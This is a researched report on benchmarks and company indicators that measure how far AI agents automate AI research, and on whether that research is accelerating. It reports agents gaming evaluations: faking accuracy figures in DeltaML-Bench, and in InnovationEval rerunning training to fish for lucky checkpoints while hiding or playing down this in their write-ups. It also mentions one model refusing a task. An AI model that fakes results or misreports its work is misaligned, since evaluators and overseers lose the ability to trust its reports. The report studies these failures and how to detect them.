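Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) reports a test in which agents had to train a language model with 124 million parameters until its loss on unseen text fell below 3.28, using as few training steps as possible. The recipe they started from needed 3,290 steps. People competing at the same task had reached 2,600, though that record was still awaiting acceptance.

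Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models and rents out computing power, tested 18 models as agents in 153 runs. Each agent had eight chips and no internet access. To claim an improvement, an agent had to train its model eight times with seeds it couldn't change (numbers that fix the random choices in training). The average loss had to be far enough below 3.28 that the chance of passing by luck was about one in a thousand.

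The score is the share of the 690-step gap that the agent closed:

share of gap closed = (3,290 − agent's steps) ÷ 690.

The results below come from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Gap closed | Length of best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 days |
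| Kimi K3, in Prime Intellect's harness | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 days |

Fable 5 finished ahead of Opus 5 partly because it ran three times as long. After a day it led by 35 steps, which is less than the typical difference of about 54 steps between two runs of the same model at that point. Prime Intellect also started at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising one, so the table shows better runs than are typical.

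The models mostly had similar ideas but differed in how they tested them. Weaker models dropped an idea after a single bad run, or attributed crashes in their own code to the idea. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and went back to old ideas after changing the recipe. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that made training worse separately but better together. Testing ideas is similar to monitoring a run, except that the agent has to judge the idea as well as the run's health.

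None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. The human record also reflects what many people learned from one another's attempts, which the agents in these runs couldn't see. In an earlier test from May, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents running on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 could see other people's proposals, and both beat the human record of the time, 2,990 steps. Those proposals may have helped GPT-5.5, but so may the additional computing time. The two agents in May used about 14,000 chip-hours between them, while GPT-5.5's best run in August used roughly 200.

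Fable 5's recipe needed 17% fewer training steps than the one it started from, but training would still take more time overall if each step took over 21% longer.

### Choosing the next experiment

AI researchers use the term "research taste" for a sense of which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured the part that concerns experiments. They wrote eight new tasks on work such as selecting pretraining data and fine-tuning models, and allowed 40 hours on one chip for each attempt. The model they were testing proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, always running on Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. A model would therefore gain no advantage from being good at programming.

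For comparison, they recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts used the same coding agent but had no AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt set the standard. Jaffe and Sherburn then calculated

efficiency = expert's chip-hours ÷ model's chip-hours to reach the same score.

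If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and the model needed 20, the model's efficiency is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because results varied between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task from all the results barely changed its average. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the coding agent and the chip, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

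An efficiency of 2.3 doesn't mean the model's final results were 2.3 times as good. Progress usually slows during a project, so a small advantage in quality can save a lot of time. For example, if the second half of an expert's 40 hours raises the score by only 5%, a model whose score is always 5% higher than the expert's would reach the expert's final score in 20 hours, giving it an efficiency of 2.

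This may help explain why the two trends in TasteVal differ so much. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results, measured against the experts', has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no clear acceleration. Quoting the three-month figure as the speed at which AI is getting better at research leaves out this slower trend.

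The tasks also suit agents because the model sees a reliable score after each experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four of the tasks and gave them to two older models. Claude Opus 5's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few tasks, the drops could be due to chance. The experts never attempted the harder version, so it isn't known how much hiding the score would have slowed them.

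The records of the attempts show weaknesses that the efficiency figure does not reflect. The best experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. It also put several training runs into one experiment, whereas the experts typically tested a single change at a time, and it seldom stopped an experiment early except because of a bug. So an agent can be good at noticing that a run has broken and still let a healthy run continue after it has stopped being useful. OpenAI's 79% success rate for monitoring may be weak evidence of how well its agents decide when to stop a healthy run.

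Jaffe and Sherburn also used an AI classifier to look for new ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions. Most followed existing recipes or combined published techniques, and none contained a component new to the literature. The experts didn't invent anything either; they adapted a published technique in 8% of their submissions and combined or tuned existing ones in the rest. A limit of forty hours on one chip may favor careful use of known methods, so TasteVal can't show whether people are still better at inventing new ones.

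### Harnesses and cheating

How evaluators set up an agent can matter as much as which model they use. In *DeltaML-Bench*, Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney (2026) gave agents 48 research papers, with their code and data, and the task of beating each paper's published result. They tested only GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are much older than the models in TasteVal, so the success rates are out of date, but the differences between setups are still informative.

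With a standard harness, GPT-5 succeeded in 9.4% of its six-hour runs. With a harness that Moukpe and colleagues built to explore several solutions and go back when one fails, it succeeded in 33.9%. When they gave GPT-5 two twelve-hour runs per task instead of four six-hour runs, the rate rose to 49.0%.

That last increase doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-5 would solve more of the tasks. If every run had the same independent chance of success, four six-hour runs would produce at least one success 81% of the time (1 − 0.661⁴), and two twelve-hour runs 74% of the time (1 − 0.51²). The real figures would be lower, because an agent that fails a hard task once will probably fail it again. But someone who can check the results and keep the best might prefer four shorter attempts.

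In one of the setups with the standard harness, agents cheated in 47.9% of runs. An agent could, for example, write code that returned an invented accuracy figure without training anything. To detect cheating, Moukpe and colleagues used one program to search the code for fixed scores and another to check that the agent had saved a trained model and that the logged loss had fallen. Language models then examined the code and the full record of the run.

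Without such checks, cheating can account for most of an agent's score. Suppose an agent succeeds honestly in 10% of runs and fakes a success in another 48%. An evaluator who accepted every reported improvement would give it a score of 58%.

Moukpe and colleagues found no cheating with their own harness, but they didn't measure how often their checks missed cheating or wrongly flagged an honest agent. They also designed the harness and the checks themselves, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the comparison.

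Changing the harness doesn't always change the result. When Jaffe and Sherburn let Claude Opus 4.8 write and run its own experiments, its efficiency was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it worked through the separate coding agent, and the confidence intervals overlap almost completely.

### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval asks agents to improve a score by inventing a method. Owen and Bye (2026) summarise the early results in the subtitle of *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*: "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

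The test concerns post-training, in which developers adapt a model after pretraining. Epoch AI picked a recent human-written paper that the tested models had never seen. The paper's method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 chip-hours to find a new method that improved on a strong existing one by as much as SDPO did. Neither model had internet access.

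GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. With equal training time, and counting only the changes that the task allowed, it achieved 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from methods that GPT-5.6 Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both agents reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the random differences between them. The best of ten identical runs is about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one on average, so a useless method can appear to work. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its final report. GPT-5.6 Sol left its reruns out of its report. Prime Intellect guards against this by requiring an average of eight runs on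 fixed seeds. It had added such rules because agents in earlier tests abused repeated runs.

Epoch AI later tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it in the write-up. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments failed. Neither matched the paper's result, and Fable 5 didn't either when Epoch AI gave it the paper. If agents can't fully reproduce the improvement even when they know the method, they are limited by more than a lack of ideas.

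The human standard was high, since researchers tend to publish the methods that work. Many people who spend 3,000 chip-hours looking for a new training method presumably find nothing worth publishing. InnovationEval therefore shows that the agents didn't match one successful project, but not how they compare with an average researcher. Epoch AI plans to repeat the test and add to it, but the ten most recent items in its *Our latest work*, which runs to 3 December 2026, don't include a new round.

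### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a question with no score to improve. They found two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but weren't yet public. One was about the "personas", or characters, that language models can adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resembles the data a model learned from.

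For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credits for chips. It had to produce a paper good enough for a top conference, which the original paper's authors then reviewed. They gave the agent's personas paper 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and its other paper 1 out of 6 ("Strong Reject").

The agents did the practical work well. They searched the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. Much of this impressed the reviewers, who thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas and found a few minor results interesting.

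The agents' problems began when their first experiments failed. They tested their most ambitious ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and then gave up on them. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other project, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no method of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the human reviewers, called the reasoning a "proof by example" fallacy.

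The agents also had AI reviewers. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, but the agents' own reviewer never did. It identified many of the problems that the human reviewers raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they did not rethink the experiments. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. It is hard to know how good the agents' own reviewer was, because a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right about these two papers.

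A single rejection from NeurIPS is normally weak evidence, because when the conference had two committees review the same papers, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected the second time. The reviewers of the AI-written papers knew their subjects far better than most reviewers do, but they also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two projects, and they disclose that some of the team are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is near. The original authors had taken months to answer the questions, and Kirgis and colleagues did not ask any human researchers to attempt them in six days.

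To check whether the harness was to blame, they repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. This agent found a real-world dataset, which was an improvement, but it used up its model budget in about two days and made no original contribution.

All these models now have successors. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that the team will keep repeating the test and plans to use GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 on more papers. Neither this study nor the other tests of research described above included Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest models Hong tested on Epoch AI's own work.

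Agents probably did much better on some tests than on others because the goals differed. An agent that sees a score after each experiment can keep trying until something works, but with an open question it needs judgment to decide what would count as an answer. The age of the models doesn't explain the gap, since the same model could do well on one test and poorly on another. Claude Opus 4.8, which produced the two rejected papers, was nearly as efficient as the best experts in TasteVal. Claude Fable 5 had the best result in Prime Intellect's test but found nothing useful in InnovationEval. Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, which may be another reason for its uneven results.

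### Two meanings of "engineering"

The study by Kirgis and colleagues and the headline about OpenAI's agents seem to conflict because they use "engineering" for different work. In the headline, agents "stumble on core software engineering", while agents in the study completed all the engineering but failed at the science.

Kirgis and colleagues used "engineering" for all the practical work in the projects, from repairing rented machines to compiling the final document, while TechRadar used it for writing inference and serving code, which neither project seems to have needed. The projects' work can be matched roughly to Epoch AI's classification and OpenAI's success rates.

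| Work in the two projects | Epoch AI's phase | How the agents did | OpenAI's closest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and repairing experiments | Run | Well | 79% (monitoring) |
| Writing code for experiments | Build | Well enough to get results | 43% (all building) |
| Writing the paper | Communicate | Finished, but hard to read | 69% (communication) |
| Choosing and dropping hypotheses | Decide, Design | Badly | Not in the press accounts |
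| Drawing conclusions | Analyse | Badly | Not in the press accounts |

The agents completed all the building work in both projects, although OpenAI's agents complete only 43% of building tasks unaided. One reason may be that an agent with six days can try again after a failure. If each attempt at a piece of code has a 43% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of five attempts works is 94%. Retrying only helps if the agent can tell that an attempt has failed.

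The code also had to meet a lower standard, since it only needed to run on the agents' own machines for a few days and nobody else had to build on it. Kirgis and colleagues found that it could reproduce the papers' results but sprawled across many folders. An engineer reviewing code for a service with thousands of users would probably have sent it back.

Two projects is also a very small sample. An agent that could finish the practical work in only half of all such projects would finish both of these a quarter of the time. The phrase "without human help" is also looser than OpenAI's measure. Kirgis and colleagues fixed a bug in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a clearer rewrite. They reasonably treated these as separate from the engineering, but a classifier that counted every human message as an intervention might have counted neither project as an unaided success.

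InnovationEval suggests that some research engineering is harder than it looks from the two projects. Implementing a known training method so that it works as well as in the original paper requires both programming and the ability to tell whether a problem lies in the method or the implementation. Fable 5.1 didn't manage this with SDPO, and Prime Intellect saw weaker models abandon good ideas because of their own bugs.

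OpenAI's success rates for choosing hypotheses and drawing conclusions are not public, and would be hard to compare with the two projects even if they were. At OpenAI, a person has usually chosen the question before an agent starts work, whereas Kirgis and colleagues let the agents decide how to answer their questions and when to give up.

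## Measures of overall research speed at OpenAI and Anthropic

Agents can do most of the practical work in a project without speeding it up much if researchers still have to wait for chips or for someone to decide what to try next. So OpenAI and Anthropic have also published measures of their research as a whole. Some cover how much their staff use agents, or how much code they produce and how many experiments they run. Others are meant to track how quickly the models are improving.

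### Agent use at OpenAI

In mid-August, a tenth of OpenAI's researchers each used more than about $7,000 worth of agent time a day at list prices. By October that threshold was $23,000, which EconoTimes reports was 105% higher than in September. Over 250 working days, $23,000 a day would come to nearly $6 million, and the median researcher's $2,400 a day to $600,000.

Press accounts disagree about what another figure, 5.7, measures. Some present it as the growth in agent use, but The Rundown AI reports it as the number of eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per day, and gives the growth as elevenfold. The Rundown AI's reading fits OpenAI's earlier data. An elevenfold rise to 5.7 implies a starting point of about half a workday, and OpenAI wrote in September that agents' total running time had been below that of human labour until June. Running time had reached 3.1 workdays per researcher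 a day by mid-August, so 5.7 in October continues the trend. That equals almost two agents per researcher running around the clock.

Between mid-August and October, the monetary value of the median researcher's agent use roughly quadrupled, while average running time nearly doubled. This suggests that an hour of agent time became about twice as expensive, although a median and an average don't necessarily move together. OpenAI's explanations for the increase include a shift to more expensive models, which can raise spending without any increase in the amount of work.

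Running time can also grow without faster progress. An agent that watches a healthy training run all night adds more than a workday to the total, and four agents working on the same bug add four times as much as one. Researchers presumably find most of this use worthwhile, but running time measures research input rather than output.

### Code and experiments

The November publication has sections on lines of code and on experiments, but neither EconoTimes nor The Rundown AI gives figures from them. In September, OpenAI reported that its researchers were contributing code faster and that they ran more experiments per active experimenter in August than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025. It noted that its available compute had also grown significantly. The additional compute would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

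Also in August, OpenAI placed new restrictions on Astra. In the following week, researchers used 59.2% less computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models. They used 17.2% more for other models, which offset about 85% of the decline. Researchers seem to have switched to experiments that were still allowed. A count of experiments would barely show this switch, even if the new experiments were less useful.

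According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into its shared code in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Growth began in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and sped up in 2026 as models worked independently for longer. Anthropic calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity rather than quality.

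Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concludes from the figure that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled the productivity of Anthropic's researchers. This result holds under all the standard economic models he considered. Some of his colleagues disagree.

Eight times as much code could mean a much smaller gain in research output. Suppose researchers still spend half their time on code and half on everything else, and extra code can partly make up for a shortage of the rest. If both halves matter equally, output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. If code accounts for only a third of the work, output doubles.

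Readers of Kwa's note on the forum LessWrong discussed a stricter possibility, in which every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. A researcher who had spent half the time coding could then finish at most twice as many projects, even if coding became instant, and would need only twice as much code. If the amount of code rose eightfold, much of the extra code would not be contributing to finished projects. One reader described a similar pattern in product development, where easier coding lets people test more ideas but they find good ones about as often as before.

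### The share of work that Claude leads

Anthropic has also estimated how much of its research and development Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Leading a task in this sense closely resembles level 4 on Epoch AI's scale of automation, whereas OpenAI's unaided success rate is closer to level 5.

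| | Anthropic's 26% | OpenAI's 79% and 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | AI research and development at the company | Tasks of one type that researchers delegated |
| Weighting | Human working time | Number of tasks |
| Human help | Allowed | Counts against the agent |
| Main evidence | Ratings, some of them by Claude | Outcomes, as judged by an AI classifier |

A laboratory can score high on one measure and low on the other. If researchers delegated only a tenth of their work, agents could have an 80% unaided success rate while leading no more than a tenth of the laboratory's work. If researchers delegated everything but had to correct the agent once in each task, the success rate would be zero, even though agents could lead all the work. Anthropic's 26% is therefore not evidence that Claude is worse than OpenAI's agents at monitoring training runs (79%) or about as good at writing serving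 code (25%).

The rise since February is more informative than the 26% figure, if Anthropic measured both months the same way. But a newer Claude may rate Claude's contribution more generously than an older one did.

### Capability indexes

A laboratory could also measure how quickly its models improve, which is closer to what people mean by the speed of AI research. A single benchmark measures this poorly, because models score near zero while the test is too hard and near 100% once it is too easy. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, using all the available scores to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty. This puts models on one scale even if they took different tests.

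OpenAI included an "OpenAI ECI" among the research outputs in its November publication. The name suggests a version of Epoch AI's index for OpenAI's own models. Neither EconoTimes nor The Rundown AI reports its values, so their coverage doesn't show whether OpenAI's models have been improving faster. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI will keep tracking capability measures for signs of recursive self-improvement.

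An index can rise faster for reasons unrelated to AI agents. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability have gained 6 points a year. One new approach to training thus more than doubled the rate of progress, at a time when agents did little of the research.

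### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, provides the most detailed outside evidence on a whole laboratory. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR carried it out. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

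METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. METR compared how quickly scores rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before.

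The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic's models improved about as much in one year as they previously would have in two. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, so the uncertainty is wider than the confidence interval suggests. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that the AECI underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's later progress look too fast. Another is that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

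The answer also depends on whether the data show a change of pace or a single jump. Anthropic's Mythos models, introduced in 2026, scored much higher than its earlier ones. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a jump at Mythos with the same pace before and after, but argues that the unreleased Anthropic models in METR's data rule this out. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace also fits well. That would be a smaller increase in pace than METR's main estimate.

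A jump could come from a larger training run. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considered this in May, when Mythos was new. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested that it was about five times as large. If Anthropic had increased its training compute unusually quickly, it might have brought forward some progress without being able to sustain the pace. Todd also thought that the high score could be a fluke, or that Anthropic might have caught up after lagging on Epoch AI's index. The later internal models make a fluke much less likely, but extra compute may still have contributed.

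METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and called this judgment substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the first speed-up in late 2025. If 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 came from AI, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI. AI would then have made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

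Outsiders can't check why METR gives AI so much of the credit. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help competitors move faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that the redacted details include METR's reasons for believing that AI explains the continued fast pace. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

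METR's conclusion still deserves considerable weight. METR saw data that no other outside group has described, and according to Mowshowitz, its staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they were unlikely to be looking for one. But METR could not compare Anthropic with a version of the company that had no agents. It had to use judgment to separate the agents' effect from the effects of extra compute, new staff and better methods, and the public has to trust that judgment.

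### Public records of optimisation

METR's August analysis found no clear sign that agents had sped up public work on making algorithms more efficient in any of the seven areas it examined. One might expect such a speedup if agents were already making AI research much faster. The chess program Stockfish, for instance, gained about 50 points of playing strength a year between 2013 and 2026, and that rate did not increase. Only one change to its main code credited a language model, and it made the program 0.6% faster.

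AI had contributed more to training small models. In a competition to train an image classifier as quickly as possible, an AI system cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, though past improvements had often been as large. In the nanoGPT competition, which involves training a small language model, METR counted five contributions credited to AI. Together they accounted for a fairly small share of the total progress, although people may have used AI for other contributions without mentioning it.

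Three differences weaken these results as evidence against METR's assessment of Anthropic. The public records mostly measure improvements in algorithms on fixed hardware or a fixed problem, while the AECI also rises when a company trains a model with more compute. Agents inside a company can use far more chips than most hobbyists can afford. The August analysis also stopped about three months before the Anthropic assessment, while agent use was growing quickly, at least at OpenAI.

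METR pointed out that companies may also keep their best discoveries secret, though it cited some that they had announced. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored the training of a small model that guesses a larger model's next words, so that the larger one can check several at once. The resulting improvements made serving more than 15% more efficient.

Secrecy makes it hard to test whether research has accelerated out of public view. If public records show no change, outsiders can't tell whether the companies have many secret discoveries or few.

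### How acceleration could compound

Cotra argues that even a doubling of overall progress would imply a huge effect on researchers. Models improve both because researchers find better methods and because companies use more compute to train them. If each used to account for half of the progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, progress from better methods has to triple for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for some acceleration that doesn't come from AI.

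Finding better methods also takes compute, because researchers have to test their ideas. If labour and compute matter equally, doubling the rate of discovery without more compute requires four times as much labour, and tripling it requires nine times as much. Researchers also use up the easiest improvements sooner when they work faster, so maintaining the pace takes even more labour. Cotra roughly estimates that agents must now be multiplying researchers' labour by about ten, as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passed. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a gain of about twelve times.

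If agents keep improving, they could speed up the research that produces their successors, and those successors would speed up research further. Suppose each year's worth of progress at the old pace doubled the speed of research. The first year's worth would take 12 months, the next 6, then 3, and an endless series would fit into two years. No real process could continue this way forever, but a few rounds would produce far more capable systems. Cotra writes that simply extending the trend implies superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year.

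The timing depends heavily on how quickly improvements become harder to find. If each round also required one and a half times as much work as the one before, it would take three quarters as long, and the series would last four years. If each round required twice as much work, every round would last 12 months and progress would never speed up, despite the help from agents.

The tenfold estimate for Anthropic is also hard to reconcile with evidence from OpenAI. If agents had multiplied researchers' labour by ten at OpenAI, a team should have been willing to give up about 90% of its headcount to keep them, but the median answer in OpenAI's survey was 40%. Anthropic's agents may be more useful, OpenAI's respondents may have been valuing only the newest models, or the estimate for Anthropic may be too high. Staff reports of a twelvefold gain are weak support for the estimate, since developers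 in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

### What one slow step does to the total

Others expect the least automated steps and the supply of compute to set the pace. If *u* is the share of a project's time that goes to steps agents can't speed up, and agents make everything else *k* times as fast, then

total speed-up = 1 ÷ (*u* + (1 − *u*) ÷ *k*).

Engineers know this as Amdahl's law. However fast the other steps become, the total can never exceed 1 ÷ *u*.

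| Share of time agents can't speed up | Speed-up if the rest is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if the rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 25% | 3.1 | 4 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 100 |

Suppose a new model takes six months: two for people to develop and code the ideas, two for large experiments and two for the final training run. If agents make the people's work ten times as fast but the company has no more chips, the model takes 4.2 months, so overall development is only 1.4 times as fast. Even an agent that did all the people's work instantly would save only two months. Agents that monitor runs well can prevent delays in the other four months, but they can't shorten a training run that has no problems.

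In its August analysis, METR quotes a real example from Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms. AlphaEvolve made an important part of the code for training Gemini 23% faster, but this cut total training time by only 1%. By the same formula, that part accounted for about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that.

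The same formula applies to Anthropic's 26%, the share of work that Claude led in August. If that work had taken people no time and nothing else had changed, researchers would have become only 1.35 times as productive. For a tenfold gain, they would also have had to do the other 74% more than seven times as fast. Claude may have led much more of the work by October, but even if its share had reached 50%, a tenfold gain would have required researchers to do the rest five times as fast.

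A defender of the tenfold estimate can reply that the formula holds only if researchers keep doing the same mix of work. If an agent can run a hundred small tests in an afternoon, a researcher may not need to choose among them so carefully. Better code can also get more out of the same chips, so compute limits research less. Mowshowitz reports that METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

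But tests that use few resources can replace careful thought only if someone can recognise a good result. In the open-ended research tests, agents ran hundreds of experiments and still drew poor conclusions. If that weakness persists, it could hold back the whole process even as unaided success rates for other tasks approach 100%. Trying ideas on small models also helps less if the question is how a method works in a very large one.

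Neither argument establishes how fast future progress will be. The bottleneck calculation gives a firm limit only if some important step resists automation, and agents took over a good deal of new work during 2026. Cotra's extrapolation holds only if each gain in research speed outweighs the growing difficulty of the next improvement, and one year of data from one company can't show that it will.

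### Publishing indicators

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that when OpenAI called for required public tracking of recursive self-improvement in September, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed common measurements and incident reporting as part of a system of national and international standards. EconoTimes reports that in November OpenAI renewed its proposal for published indicators but gave no date for its own next update.

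OpenAI publishes how often its agents succeed unaided on delegated tasks, while Anthropic publishes the share of work that Claude leads, so readers can't use these figures to tell which company has automated more of its research. The companies would be easier to compare if both published both measures using the same definitions. If they also published the number of tasks of each type and length, outsiders could check whether a rise in success came from better agents or easier tasks.

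*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report described AI as speeding up the company's research considerably, but not yet doubling its pace. The private version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

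The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at about that point. According to Cotra, Anthropic would cross it if its models' overall progress were twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, and the increase were plausibly due to AI. In early November, Anthropic stated in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the policy's early warning threshold.

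Requiring companies to publish would raise the same problem as METR's assessment, because the most informative evidence may also help competitors. Companies could publish simple indicators and show the confidential data to a regulator or an outside evaluator. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress ask to see METR's full report on Anthropic and subpoena it if necessary.
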